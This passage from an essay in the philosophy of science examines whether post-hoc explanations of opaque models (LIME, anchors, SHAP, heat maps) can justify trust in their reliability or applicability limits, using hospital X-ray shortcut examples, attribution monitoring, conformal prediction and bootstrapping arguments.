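Scientists often train a model on something they want to understand, such as brain activity, and then treat an explanation of the model as a discovery about the brain. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this inference fails even when the model is perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful. They describe a chain of approximations:

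$$f \xleftarrow{\ \phi\ } h^* \xleftarrow{\ E\ } g^*$$

Here $f$ is the phenomenon, such as the true relation between scans and a disease. The trained model $h^*$ approximates the phenomenon, and the explanation $g^*$, produced by a method $E$, approximates the model. $\phi$ is the link between the model and the world. Researchers assess reliability by comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison involves examining how the phenomenon works, so Oh and Jin conclude that the two together cannot show that the model works the way the phenomenon does.

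They develop the argument through three cases. The first is the COVID-19 study by DeGrave and colleagues, in which the networks used the letters that show a patient's left or right side and lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The saliency maps correctly highlighted these letters, but they highlighted lung opacities in the same way. The researchers had to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for to recognise the letters as a shortcut.

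The next case is a shortcut that validation tests cannot expose. Staff may position sick patients differently for an X-ray, and a network could use the position instead of the disease. If position and disease are perfectly correlated in every population anyone can test, a model that uses position will make the same predictions as one that uses the disease, so the two will get identical scores.

A single sick patient positioned like a healthy one would show whether the model relies on positioning or disease. Researchers could create such a case by editing an image or look for one in a ward that positions everyone the same way. They would need to know something about position and disease beforehand to do either.

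In the last case, two models give the right output for every possible input, but only one computes it by the same steps as nature. Both are perfectly reliable, and both could have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist who took each explanation as a description of nature would be right about one model and wrong about the other, despite having the same evidence for both. Oh and Jin consider the correct belief lucky, and so not knowledge.

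### From mechanisms to applicability limits

Oh and Jin's conclusion is about how phenomena work. They do not extend it to the question of where a model should not be used, but doing so is fairly simple. Whether a feature stays predictive at another hospital is also a fact about the world, so good results at one hospital and a faithful explanation do not establish that the model will work at the next.

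Take the model from the earlier examples that ignores the lung and uses only the tag, $f = 0.1 + 0.8T$. At a city hospital, staff use the portable scanner that prints the tags mostly for the sickest patients. At a rural hospital, they use it whenever the main scanner is busy. Each hospital scans 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have pneumonia, and prints 220 tags:

| | City hospital | Rural hospital |
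|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia and tag | 180 | 44 |
| Pneumonia, no tag | 20 | 156 |
| No pneumonia, tag | 40 | 176 |
| No pneumonia, no tag | 760 | 624 |
| Correct answers | 94.0% | 66.8% |
| Attribution for a tag, with an untagged reference | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The attribution is correct at both hospitals, but the model misses 20 cases of pneumonia at the city hospital and 156 at the rural one. At the rural hospital, it does worse than a program that labels every patient healthy.

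The explanation is still useful to someone who knows, or can find out, how the scans are taken. Anyone who knew that the model relied on the tag could have asked the rural staff how they used the portable scanner and predicted the failure before the first patient arrived. Similarly, no available validation test can distinguish a model that uses the patients' position from one that uses the disease, but a faithful explanation can. A radiologist could then name wards where the model might fail.

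The model with unnatural workings matters much less here, because a model that gives the right answer for every possible input has no limits to discover, even if its calculations are strange.

Designers can also build knowledge about the world into the model from the start. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation*, a 2026 paper, argues that generic networks mostly fail to represent their targets and proposes that constraints drawn from theory can help. Oh and Jin grant that a faithful explanation of a suitably constrained model may describe the phenomenon, but they attribute this to the designers' assumptions. A hospital can still benefit from those assumptions. If designers give a network only the part of the image that contains the lungs, a tag in the corner cannot affect it, though a chest tube still could.

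### Evidence for the link, and features without names

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, uses "link uncertainty" to mean a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is supposed to explain. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation illustrates the idea. Two types of coin, representing people of different races, sit on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other type, it moves to the nearest free square, and after enough moves the board is segregated.

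Anyone can follow every move in Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation, so a post-hoc explanation would add nothing. But the model cannot show whether a real city became segregated through residents' preferences about their neighbors or through racist institutions. Researchers had to study real people to find out, and years later they found limited evidence that preferences play a part. Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it represents, limits understanding more than opacity does. Her claim is about understanding, not safe use, but Schelling's model also shows that someone can know exactly how a model works and still not know which cities it applies to.

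Explanations are even harder to use when a network relies on a feature for which people have no concept. Boge describes an "Actually Smart Hans Problem", a play on the Clever Hans effect, in which scientific success goes beyond human understanding. He quotes a staff member of Foldit, an online game about protein folding, who said that the program AlphaFold had made it easier to predict a protein's structure from its sequence but had not directly improved understanding of how the two are related.

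Suppose a skin-cancer model relied on a real sign of cancer that no dermatologist had a name for. A heat map might mark the right patch of skin, but dermatologists could not predict from it whether the sign looks the same on older or darker skin. They could still test the model on patients with such skin, but the map would do little to help them decide which patients to test first.

### How far a local explanation reaches

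Some explanation methods might at least show where their own descriptions of the model stop being accurate. LIME does not, because its user chooses the size of the neighbourhood in which it imitates the model. In *Anchors*, LIME's inventors, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), acknowledge this problem and give an example from a model that judges whether a sentence is favourable. In one sentence containing "not bad", LIME gave "not" a positive influence. A reader who applied this explanation to a sentence containing "not good" would misjudge the model.

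The researchers measured the problem by simulating users who applied each LIME explanation to every case in a test set. Across three datasets and three types of model, these users correctly predicted the model's answer 66% to 81% of the time, on average. They did better when they ignored explanations whose predictions fell below a confidence cut-off. But the right cut-off ranged from 67% to 91%, and the researchers could find it only by looking at the test answers, which a real user could not do.

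An anchor replaces LIME's weights with a rule that almost guarantees the model's answer. For the original X-ray formula and a scan with both an opacity and a tag, one anchor is "if the scan has a tag, the result is positive". A tagged scan scores either 0.5 or 0.9, and both count as positive. "If the scan has an opacity" does not work as well, because an opacity without a tag scores only 0.4. The anchor therefore identifies the shortcut and shows exactly which scans it affects.

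Each rule $A$ has a precision and a coverage:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z\mid A)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(z)=f(x)\}\big], \qquad \mathrm{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z)}\big[A(z)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the explained case, $D$ is the distribution from which the software draws other cases $z$, and $A(z)$ is 1 if $z$ satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. Precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same answer as $x$. Coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy the rule.

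The software starts with an empty rule and adds conditions one at a time, keeping the most promising candidate rules in each round. It estimates each rule's precision by running the model on samples. Among the rules it has found that very probably have a precision of at least 0.95, it chooses the one with the highest coverage. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default software for text looks for the shortest such rule instead, because coverage can take a lot of computation and shorter rules usually cover more.

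### What an anchor's precision means

For a neural network that predicted income from census records, the anchors had an average precision of 95.6% and an average coverage of 7.6%. Suppose a hospital has a similar rule for a cancer model, with 95% precision and 8% coverage. Out of 10,000 patients, the rule covers about 800. The model gives about 760 of these the same answer as the patient whose prediction the rule explains, such as "no cancer", and gives the other 40 a different answer. The rule provides no information about the remaining 9,200 patients.

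Precision compares the model's answers with each other, not with the truth. The rule's precision would still be 0.95 whether 228 or all 760 of the patients actually had cancer. An anchor therefore marks a region where the model's answers are consistent, but those answers may be wrong.

The figures also depend on the population. Suppose the 40 exceptions are patients with pacemakers, who make up 5% of those the rule covers. On a heart ward where 40% of the covered patients have pacemakers, the same rule would have a precision of 0.60.

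Testers can still use the rule to define a group to check. If they pick 59 of the 800 patients at random, confirm each diagnosis and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the model's error rate in this group is below 5%, since $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$. There are billions of possible subgroups, so it is reasonable to include some defined by features that influence the model's predictions.

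However, testing in this way would leave large gaps. Average coverage in the experiments ranged from 1.1% to 28.6% and was lowest for the neural network in each of the three datasets. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) similarly reports relatively high coverage for simpler tree models but not for a more complex one. Ribeiro and colleagues found that ten well-chosen rules could together cover only about half of the cases.

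A very long rule can be a warning. For one person in the census data, the model predicted a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000. The anchor, the rule explaining that prediction, needed nine conditions, including age, race, occupation and marital status. Almost any change to the record would have changed the answer, but the 57% probability already showed that the prediction was uncertain.

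Anchors help people recognise where an explanation stops applying. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict what models would do, and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. After seeing one anchor for the census model, the students made predictions for 43% of new cases and were right every time, whereas after one LIME explanation they made predictions for 89% and were right 68% of the time. But with a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again, students were right about 98% of the time with either method.

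### Watching for changes in attributions

A model's limits can also become apparent after a hospital starts using it, if new patients differ from earlier ones. Such changes are hard to monitor because people must often decide whether to use a prediction before they can know if it is correct (Mougan Navarro, 2025, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*). *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring attributions, which can be computed without knowing the correct answers.

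Mougan and colleagues' software calculates attributions for a set of cases like the training data and for a set of new cases. It then trains a second model to tell the two sets of attributions apart. An area under the curve near 0.5 means the second model can do little better than guess, while a higher score indicates that the attributions have changed. The second model's weights show which features are responsible for the change. They tried this on an income model trained on 2014 data from California. Data from California in 2018 produced the smallest change, and data from Puerto Rico produced the largest, mainly because of the feature for place of birth.

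Attributions can reveal a change in the data that does not appear in any single feature. In one experiment, a model had learned to predict the product of two unrelated features, which were slightly correlated in the new data. Each feature had the same distribution as before, so tests on the separate features detected no change, but the SHAP values were clearly different. Attributions can also prevent false alarms. When Mougan and colleagues shifted a feature unrelated to the right answer, a test on that feature detected a change, but the attributions stayed the same.

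They compared their monitor with simpler ones by making a change larger and measuring how closely each monitor's reading followed it. A correlation of 1 would be ideal:

| What the monitor compares | Growing correlation between two features | Growing share of an unfamiliar ethnic group |
|---|---|---|
| Each input feature separately | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| The model's predictions | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The attributions | 0.99 | 0.98 |

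The last column is for a model made of decision trees. Attributions did well in both experiments, but hardly better than the predictions, which take less computation to monitor. These figures also measure how well a monitor tracks the size of a change in the data, not whether the model is making more mistakes, so a hospital could not use them to choose the reading at which to stop using the model.

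Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect concept shift, in which the features keep the same distribution but their relation to the right answer changes. For example, a new strain of a virus might make patients seriously ill without changing how their X-rays look. The software calculates attributions from the model and the X-rays, so if both stay the same, the attributions do too.

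Monitoring attributions can even miss a change that is visible in the inputs. Suppose the city hospital adopts the rural hospital's way of using the portable scanner, and that every patient with pneumonia has an opacity and nobody else does. There are still 220 tags and 200 opacities. The model does not use opacities, so the attributions are unchanged, although accuracy has dropped from 94% to 67%. The opacities are the only evidence in the images that the tag has stopped indicating disease. A monitor that compared pairs of input features would detect that the share of tagged scans with an opacity had fallen from 82% to 20%.

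### Marking limits without an explanation

Outlier detection, which asks whether a new case resembles the training data, requires no account of how the model works. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average training case and $\Sigma$ records how the features vary together. Suppose that the widths of the heart and the chest on an X-ray have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, $D^2$ is about 4. If the heart is two above and the chest two below, $D^2$ is 80. Neither measurement is remarkable alone, but the combination is, so the software could send this patient's scan to a radiologist.

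An outlier detector may reject a scan because of a harmless new logo, and it will accept a familiar-looking patient for whom the model's shortcut fails. Mougan and colleagues also mention proofs that no method can identify unfamiliar data with certainty without further assumptions.

For images, developers often measure distances between a network's internal representations instead of between pixels. These distances can miss differences in features the network ignores. If a network ignores the lungs, tagged scans of healthy and sick patients may have almost the same internal representation, and neither will look like an outlier.

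Conformal prediction gives the user a set of possible answers instead of one. To build it, developers take $n$ cases with known answers that they did not use in training. They score each case by how little probability the model gave to the right answer, for example 0.1 if the model gave it a probability of 0.9. For an error rate of at most $\alpha$, the cut-off $q$ is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ when they sort the scores from lowest to highest. The set for a new case contains every answer whose score would be no higher than $q$:

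$$C(x) = \{y : 1-\hat p(y\mid x) \le q\}, \qquad P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee holds for any model, however opaque, as long as the new cases come from the same population as the $n$ known ones. It holds only on average over that population, so with $\alpha = 0.1$, the sets could omit the right answer for everyone in a group that makes up 10% of the patients.

The city hospital has 1,000 known cases. The tag model gives 940 of them a score of 0.1 and the other 60 a score of 0.9. The cut-off is the 901st lowest score, which is 0.1, so every set contains only the answer that the model favours, and 94% of the sets are correct. If the rural hospital used the same cut-off, its doctors would also see one answer in each set, but only 67% of the sets would be correct, far below the promised 90%.

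The rural hospital could avoid this by confirming the diagnoses of 100 of its own patients. About 67 would score 0.1 and 33 would score 0.9. The 91st lowest score would be 0.9, so every set would contain both "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Doctors could then see, without knowing anything about tags, that the model was useless at that level of reliability. But the method requires confirmed local diagnoses, whereas an explanation of the model and a conversation about the scanner could have alerted doctors to the problem without any.

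### What toxicologists require

Chemists have long faced the same problem with models that predict a substance's toxicity from its molecular structure. In 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for assessing such models for use in regulation. A model should have a defined endpoint (the effect it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, and suitable measures of its fit, robustness and predictive power. Under the fifth principle, it should also have a mechanistic interpretation, but only "if possible".

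The OECD therefore treats limits on a model's use as essential and an account of the mechanism as desirable, which is close to what a reliabilist would recommend. Chemists often define a model's domain by the range of each feature in the training data, such as molecular weight or solubility in fat, or by a chemical's distance from the training examples. Neither method requires a theory of why the chemical is poisonous.

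Knowing the mechanism can still improve the limits. Many industrial chemicals harm fish by dissolving into their cell membranes, so a simple model can predict toxicity from solubility in fat. Acrolein, a pungent substance in smoke, has ordinary molecular weight and solubility, but it reacts chemically with proteins and kills fish at far lower concentrations than such a model predicts. Limits based only on ranges of weight and solubility could include acrolein, whereas a toxicologist who knows why the model works would exclude reactive chemicals.

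We know this limit from chemistry, since the model has only one feature and needs no explaining. A deep network for X-rays has no such short list of features, so Scorzato thinks nobody can state its range. A post-hoc explanation might suggest a few features whose range a hospital should check, such as image brightness. But the hospital would have to test the model at different brightness levels to find where it starts to fail.

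### When an update moves the limits

Even well-tested limits apply only to the tested version of the model. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes how developers retrain models on new data to keep up with changes in patients, equipment or record-keeping. The updated model may give a different answer for the same patient. If two hospitals update their copies separately on local data, the two copies may also start to give different answers from each other.

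An update that improves a model's overall accuracy can still make it worse for some patients. Suppose the old version makes 600 errors on 10,000 yes/no diagnoses and the new one makes 500. The new version might have corrected 100 errors and made no new ones. At the other extreme, it might have corrected all 600 and made 500 new ones. Then 1,100 patients would get a different diagnosis, and the new diagnosis would be wrong for 500 of them. If those 500 errors were concentrated among patients with a rare disorder, the update would have made the model less reliable for that group despite improving its overall accuracy.

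Doctors also learn informally when to trust a model, and an update can make what they learned misleading. Hatherley cites research in which updates disrupted users' expectations and made human-model teams perform much worse until the users adjusted. He argues that post-hoc explanations cannot show what an update has changed, because they describe only the current version.

That is true of a single explanation, but a hospital that keeps the old version can explain both versions and compare the explanations. Hatherley himself suggests developing explanations of why two versions treat similar patients differently, though he warns that these would also be approximations and could overload doctors. A simpler check is to run both versions on the same stored records and list every patient for whom the output changes. In the extreme example, the list would contain 1,100 patients, including all 500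 whom the update had harmed. An explanation might then help the hospital work out what those 500 have in common.

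## Does relying on explanations bring back unverified trust?

A hospital that uses explanations to choose its tests relies on two pieces of software, the model and the program that explains it. Reliabilists ask for reasons to think the model is reliable. If the hospital has no comparable reasons to trust the explanation program, it is again trusting software that nobody has checked.

### The displacement argument

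Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, raised this objection against people who want to justify medical AI by making it transparent. They call the opaque model A and the explanation method P. In their example, A classifies pictures of skin cancers and moles, and P relates the size, shape and colour of a mole to A's answer. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A doctor who trusts A because it is transparent must be justified in believing that P shows how A works.
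2. All the doctor has is P's output, such as a heat map or a decision tree, and the belief that this output represents A's inner workings.
3. For all the doctor knows, P is as opaque as A. It might group cases misleadingly or ignore variables that matter.
4. The output of an opaque procedure gives the doctor no good reason to believe anything about A until someone shows that the procedure is itself transparent.
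5. The doctor is therefore not justified in believing that A is transparent, and the problem has moved from A to P.

Durán and Jongsma make the same complaint about audits that describe an algorithm only at a high level.

Premise 1 just states what the transparency view requires. Premise 2 is a fair description of many doctors, but an engineer who can run the model can also check P's output against it. Premises 3 and 4 are more doubtful.

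### What exactly is opaque?

LIME's explanation of the X-ray with an opacity and a tag was the formula $g = 0.036 + 0.38L + 0.48T$, which anyone can read. The procedure that produced it is public and has four steps. Nobody could follow a real run by hand, because the software may query the model thousands of times, but nobody could calculate the average weight of a country's population by hand either. The doctor's real difficulty is not knowing whether 0.38 and 0.48 describe the model correctly. In cases like this, premise 3 rests on a confusion between an opaque method and an unverified one.

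The difference matters because people can often verify a simple surrogate. Suppose the software makes 299 new altered copies of the X-ray, none used to fit the formula, and the formula comes within 0.05 of the model's output every time. Since $0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$, the engineer can be 95% confident that the formula would be that close on more than 99% of such copies. The check takes seconds and requires no confirmed diagnoses, because the formula only has to match the model's output.

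The check covers only copies that the software makes in the same way. As with any surrogate, a copy that matches the model's outputs may still reach them by different steps.

Some explanation methods are themselves opaque. DeGrave and colleagues used generative networks to make X-rays of healthy people look like those of people with COVID-19, and the rules such a network follows are no easier to read than those of the model it helps explain.

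Reliabilists should reject premise 4 in any case. They do not require A to be transparent, and it would be odd to demand more of P than of A. The premise works better against people who think that only transparency can justify a belief, since they would need another method to explain P, and then another to explain that one. But even they can sometimes stop early. For example, a saliency map shows gradients, and an engineer can check a gradient by brightening one pixel very slightly and measuring how much the output changes.

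Durán and Jongsma say in their abstract that more transparency is not always necessary, but later in the paper they call transparency the right type of reliability indicator and "necessary, although not sufficient". Ferrario and Loi point out this conflict in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* and think that reliabilists should say transparency is unnecessary.

The remaining part of the displacement argument is a demand that reliabilists already make of other checks under the JJ-principle. Anyone who relies on P needs reasons to think P is reliable for the task they use it for, although some tasks require very little of P.

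### Suggestions that a test can settle

Philosophers of science distinguish how people arrive at an idea from what justifies believing it. Hans Reichenbach called these the context of discovery and the context of justification. If a chemist gets a hypothesis from a dream and then confirms it in the laboratory, nobody has to trust the dream. Likewise, testers might not have to trust explanations if they use them only to come up with hypotheses.

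Mathematics provides an unusually clear example. In 2021, mathematicians working with DeepMind trained a network to predict a property of knots called the signature from measurements of each knot's geometry. Gradients showed that three of the measurements influenced the network most. The mathematicians guessed how these three relate to the signature, found cases that violated their guess, corrected it and proved a theorem. The proof doesn't use the network or its gradients, so a reader can accept the theorem without trusting either.

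Zednik and Boelsen (2020), in *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that explanations can give scientists starting points for research. One of their examples, which they admit is hypothetical, concerns Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from patients' records. Software might find that the predicted risk of type 2 diabetes falls if an overweight patient loses weight and also has no sleep apnoea. This could prompt researchers to study the two conditions together. But the network may be wrong about diabetes, so Zednik and Boelsen call such causal conclusions "insecure" and expect further experiments to determine whether they are correct. The journal version, *Scientific Exploration and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes the benefit as greater efficiency and scope in research.

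They contrast this with a bank's credit model, where the question is about the model itself. If software finds that a higher income would improve an applicant's score, then a higher income will improve it. Like the bank, a tester is usually asking about the model itself. When software changes one entry in a record, runs the model and reports a different answer, that report is already a test result, which the tester can quickly repeat.

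Boge and Mosig (2025) argue in *Put it to the Test* that the outputs of explanation methods, or the explanations scientists build on them, must be testable if they are to help anyone understand the world. The same condition makes sense for testing a model. For example, the claim "The network is looking at the wrong part of the chest" is too vague to test until someone says which change to the image should change the output, and in which direction.

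Boge and Mosig illustrate the value of explanation with scurvy. James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured the disease, and from 1797 the British navy gave every sailor a daily ration. Yet the remedy kept failing for more than a century. Boiling the juice or keeping it in copper weakened it, and the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. The discovery of vitamin C eventually explained the failures. Lind's trial had shown that lemons were reliable, but not under which conditions. Still, the navy did not need the correct explanation to find at least one of these conditions. Even a wrong theory about cooked food could have prompted a surgeon to give boiled juice to some patients and fresh juice to others.

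The reply works well for the tests that people run. It does not cover the tests they decide to skip. Suppose a team has listed 50 features that a skin-cancer model might dangerously depend on and can afford to test five. There is a 20% chance that the model depends on one of the 50. An explanation method ranks the features, the team tests the top five conclusively, and the model passes every test. If $h$ is the chance that the method would have ranked a dangerous feature in the top five, the probability that the model still has one is

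$$\frac{0.2(1-h)}{0.2(1-h)+0.8}$$

| Chance that the method ranks the dangerous feature in the top five | Remaining chance of a dangerous dependence |
|---|---|
| 10% (no better than a random order) | 18% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 95% | 1% |

The team did the same work and got the same results in every row. Whether those results should reassure it depends almost entirely on $h$, which nobody has measured, so relying on them brings back unverified trust. A failure on any of the five tests would have counted against the model whatever the value of $h$.

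The team can measure the problem by using part of its budget to test features that the method ranked low. Suppose it tests two randomly chosen low-ranked features in each of 40 models, and all 80 tests come out clean. It can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 3.7% of low-ranked features are dangerous. Because each model has 45 low-ranked features, that limit still allows an average of more than one and a half dangerous ones per model. Lowering it to less than one for every ten models would take about 1,350 clean tests. A single hospital probably couldn't run that many, but a group of hospitals could share the work.

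### Can an explanation method earn trust by its record?

People who look through a microscope believe that the cell has the shape they see, although few could describe the path of the light. Durán uses the microscope to show how reliability indicators work. He attributes its reliability to the laws of optics that guide its design and calibration, to what the observer already knows, and to a scientific community that can judge what observers report.

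Explanation methods do fairly well on design. Duede doubts that scientists can trust deep learning the way they trust instruments. But LIME is more like an instrument than the networks it explains are, because people chose and published every step of its procedure. The other two supports are weaker. Hardly anyone in the survey by Kaur and colleagues could say what the scores in an explanation meant, and researchers still disagree about how to tell whether an explanation is faithful.

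People can also build up a record of a microscope's reliability by pointing it at things whose shape they know. The philosopher Ian Hacking gave the example of a grid that a draughtsman draws at full size and a machine shrinks until it is invisible. Anyone who looks at the tiny grid through a microscope sees the pattern that the draughtsman drew. The nearest equivalent for an explanation method is a test on a model with a planted fault. But light passes through a grid and a cell according to the same laws, so success with one is a good reason to expect success with the other. We have no similar reason to expect a method that reveals a planted hospital tag to also reveal a dependence that nobody planted, such as one on the exposure of the image.

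Developers could build another kind of record by logging the results of following up explanations. Suppose a laboratory edits 100 features that an explanation method highlighted, and the model's output changes as expected in 70 cases. For similar models and images, the laboratory can then expect roughly 60% to 78% of highlighted features to affect the output as expected. This record is useful, and the laboratory can build it without knowing the correct explanations because it checks each feature against the model's own output. However, the record can't show how many important features the method missed, because the laboratory edited only highlighted ones.

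Oh defends explanation methods by applying computational reliabilism to the methods themselves. On this view, SHAP needs good reliability indicators of Durán's three types, but it does not have to be transparent. Oh also proposes "bounded factivity", under which an explanation may simplify as long as its users state the limits within which they take it to be true.

Oh's main example is a 2024 study by Klein and colleagues, who trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes in sections of human pancreas stained for six markers. Explanations suggested that the best model relied more on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures than on beta cells, the insulin producers that most accounts of the disease focus on. Other patterns in the explanations led the researchers to measure the distance between fat cells and islets, the clusters that contain beta cells. After adjusting for age, sex, body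 mass index, patient group and staining method, they found that islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes.

The measured distances are good evidence about the pancreas, but they do less to support Oh's broader argument. The researchers' belief about fat cells rests on measurements, so the explanations served only as suggestions. The measurements would be most convincing if they came from new tissue, since measuring the same samples again would reproduce any chance pattern in them. One confirmed suggestion is also little evidence that the explanation methods are reliable, and it can't show which important features they missed. Oh acknowledges that the defence relies on a single case study and that bounded factivity has no measurable criteria yet.

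Ferrario and Loi find it implausible that explanations could indicate the reliability of the model being explained. To trust a model, in their sense, is to rely on it with little monitoring because one justifiably believes that it is reliable. Explanations would therefore have to support that belief and so lead people to check the model less. But displaying an explanation does not make a model more accurate, and a doctor who studies explanations to catch errors is monitoring the model more closely. Explanations may help developers find and repair a fault, but then tests of the repaired model, not the explanations, justify relying on it. Ferrario and Loi add that a model with explanations and limited testing deserves no more trust than an unexplained model that has succeeded on many more, and more varied, cases.

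This argument is persuasive about a finished model, but the choice of tests matters more than it implies. Suppose a heat map leads developers to test tagged and untagged scans separately, and the model does equally well on both. That result is stronger evidence than another average over all scans, and the developers might not have run the test without the map. But the evidence is still the test result, and it would be just as strong if a radiologist had suggested the test.

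### When the explanation method picks its own tests

A method's good record is weak evidence of its reliability if the method itself helped to produce that record. Epistemologists have studied this problem for other sources of belief. In the 1980s, William Alston called an argument for a source's reliability epistemically circular when a person must rely on that source to accept the premises. For example, someone might argue that their eyesight is reliable by listing many occasions on which they looked at something and saw it correctly. This argument is not circular in the ordinary sense, because its conclusion is not one of its premises. Alston thought it could justify its conclusion if the person's eyesight was reliable. But someone who believed in crystal balls could argue that they are reliable in the same way.

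In a well-known example from Jonathan Vogel (2000), Roxanne believes whatever her car's petrol gauge shows, although she has never checked its accuracy. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Her conclusion may be true, but this procedure, which philosophers call bootstrapping, could never have revealed a broken gauge.

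Vogel used the example against reliabilism. If Roxanne can gain knowledge from a reliable gauge without any reason to think it reliable, it is hard to say which of her steps is wrong. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the same problem arises for any theory that lets a person gain knowledge from a source before knowing that the source is reliable. Durán and Formanek's version of reliabilism is less vulnerable to this objection because they require reasons for trusting a check, although they can't say where the need for further reasons stops.

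People can bootstrap with heat maps too. Suppose a radiologist sees that a map is bright over the lung and thinks, "A good pneumonia model would use the lung, so the map must be accurate." The radiologist then concludes from the map that the model is good. This reasoning is circular, because the radiologist judged the map accurate by assuming that the model was good. If the map had been bright over the shoulder, a radiologist who already trusted the model could have dismissed the map as faulty.

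A less obvious version involves real tests. When the investigator explained the toy X-ray model with a reference image that also had a tag, SHAP gave the opacity a value of 0.4 and the tag a value of zero. The investigator now checks SHAP by editing the opacity out of 50 scans that have both features. Each time, the output falls from 0.9 to 0.5, a drop that matches SHAP's value for the opacity. The investigator concludes that SHAP describes the model well and that the tag can be ignored. But covering the tag instead on any of those scans would have lowered the output from 0.9 to 0.4.

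The investigator has done better than Roxanne, because the tests could have failed to lower the output. The 50 results are good evidence about the opacity, but they aren't evidence about the tag, which nobody tested because SHAP gave it a value of zero. A single test of the tag would have exposed the problem. To avoid this mistake, testers need to choose some features to test without the method's help, either at random or from knowledge of the subject.

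### Grounds for doubt

People might still be able to rely on explanations without bringing back unverified trust if they use them only to doubt a model. Durán nearly allows this in a footnote to his discussion of Wu and Zhang's classifier of "criminal" faces. He grants that a supporter of post-hoc explanations could argue that the classifier was not using scientifically relevant features of the pictures. He adds that explanations could in principle identify features that refer to knowledge of the subject, such as a list of characteristics linked to criminality, and so provide evidence for claims about justification.

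If a heat map had shown the network responding to the corners of the mouth, a criminologist would have had good reason to object, since no accepted theory of crime mentions them. But a heat map that highlighted a more plausible feature would not have given the criminologist good reason to trust the network, because it could not have shown that the network used the feature sensibly or that nothing else affected the output. It is also hard to imagine what facial feature would be a plausible sign of criminality.

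Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) describe a similar asymmetry in *Justifiability and AI*. They imagine a simple, fully transparent program that allocates donated organs by fair criteria, except that it reduces a patient's chance of fair treatment by a tenth for driving a red sports car. People who understood the program would trust it less. Babic and colleagues conclude that understanding is not enough for trust, but add that it can be enough for distrust.

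In their example, people read the program's actual rule. A post-hoc explanation would give them only a claim that red sports cars influenced its output, and that claim might be wrong. It would still justify a check, because someone could change the car in a patient's record and run the program again. If the patient's place in the queue changed, doubt about the program would no longer depend on the explanation.

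Babic and colleagues think post-hoc explanations are poor reasons for trust. They distinguish a motivating reason, which moves someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the action. They think LIME and SHAP are supposed to give motivating reasons but produce rationalisations. If a bank refused Steve a loan, LIME might show how much his income and debts mattered, but it would give different weights for another applicant. Oh replies to this kind of criticism that human experts also rationalise their judgments afterwards, and that investigators can examine a computer's internal states far more systematically than a person's.

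Babic and colleagues would replace explanations with justifications. An appeals court asks whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound and normally ignores the judge's private motives. Similarly, they argue, a hospital should show that its way of allocating kidneys is morally acceptable. They think people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

This may be the right approach to a single decision, but it doesn't explain how to establish that the model is reliable. For that, the actual cause of a decision matters. A doctor could give excellent medical reasons for a correct pneumonia diagnosis that the model reached by detecting a tag, but the model would still fail at a hospital that used tags differently. An appeals court can ignore a judge's private motives because it reviews one decision at a time, whereas a tester has to predict decisions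 the model has not made yet.

Doubting a model can be risky, however. Ferrario and Loi describe a dermatologist who disagrees with a model about whether a patient has skin cancer. The model is more accurate on average than doctors with the same experience, so the dermatologist hesitates to ignore it. A heat map then shows that the pixels that most influenced the model's prediction are far from the lesion, and the dermatologist decides to overrule it. Ferrario and Loi think explanations can in this way make the doctor and the model more reliable as a pair, even though the model stays the same. They also note that data on the accuracy of such pairs are scarce, and suggest that explainability can substitute for such data.

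Whether it can depends on how often the maps look wrong when the model is right. Suppose the dermatologist and the model disagree about 100 patients, and the model is right about 60 of them:

| | Maps look wrong when the model is wrong | Maps look wrong when the model is right | Correct diagnoses if the doctor overrules the model whenever the map looks wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative maps | 20 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 68 |
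| Uninformative maps | 20 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 50 |

Always following the model would give 60 correct diagnoses. Informative maps raise that number and uninformative ones lower it, but the dermatologist can't tell the two kinds apart by looking. There is reason for caution, since heat maps recovered little of the accuracy that clinicians lost to a biased model in the randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues. If the dermatologist orders a biopsy instead of overruling the model, a misleading map puts the patient through a small procedure but doesn't by itself decide the diagnosis.

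A strict rule that explanations may count against a model but never in its favour would also be inconsistent. The probability of a fault before a review is an average of its probability after a flag and its probability after a clean review, weighted by how often each occurs:

$$P(\text{fault}) = P(\text{fault}\mid\text{flag})\,P(\text{flag}) + P(\text{fault}\mid\text{clean})\,P(\text{clean})$$

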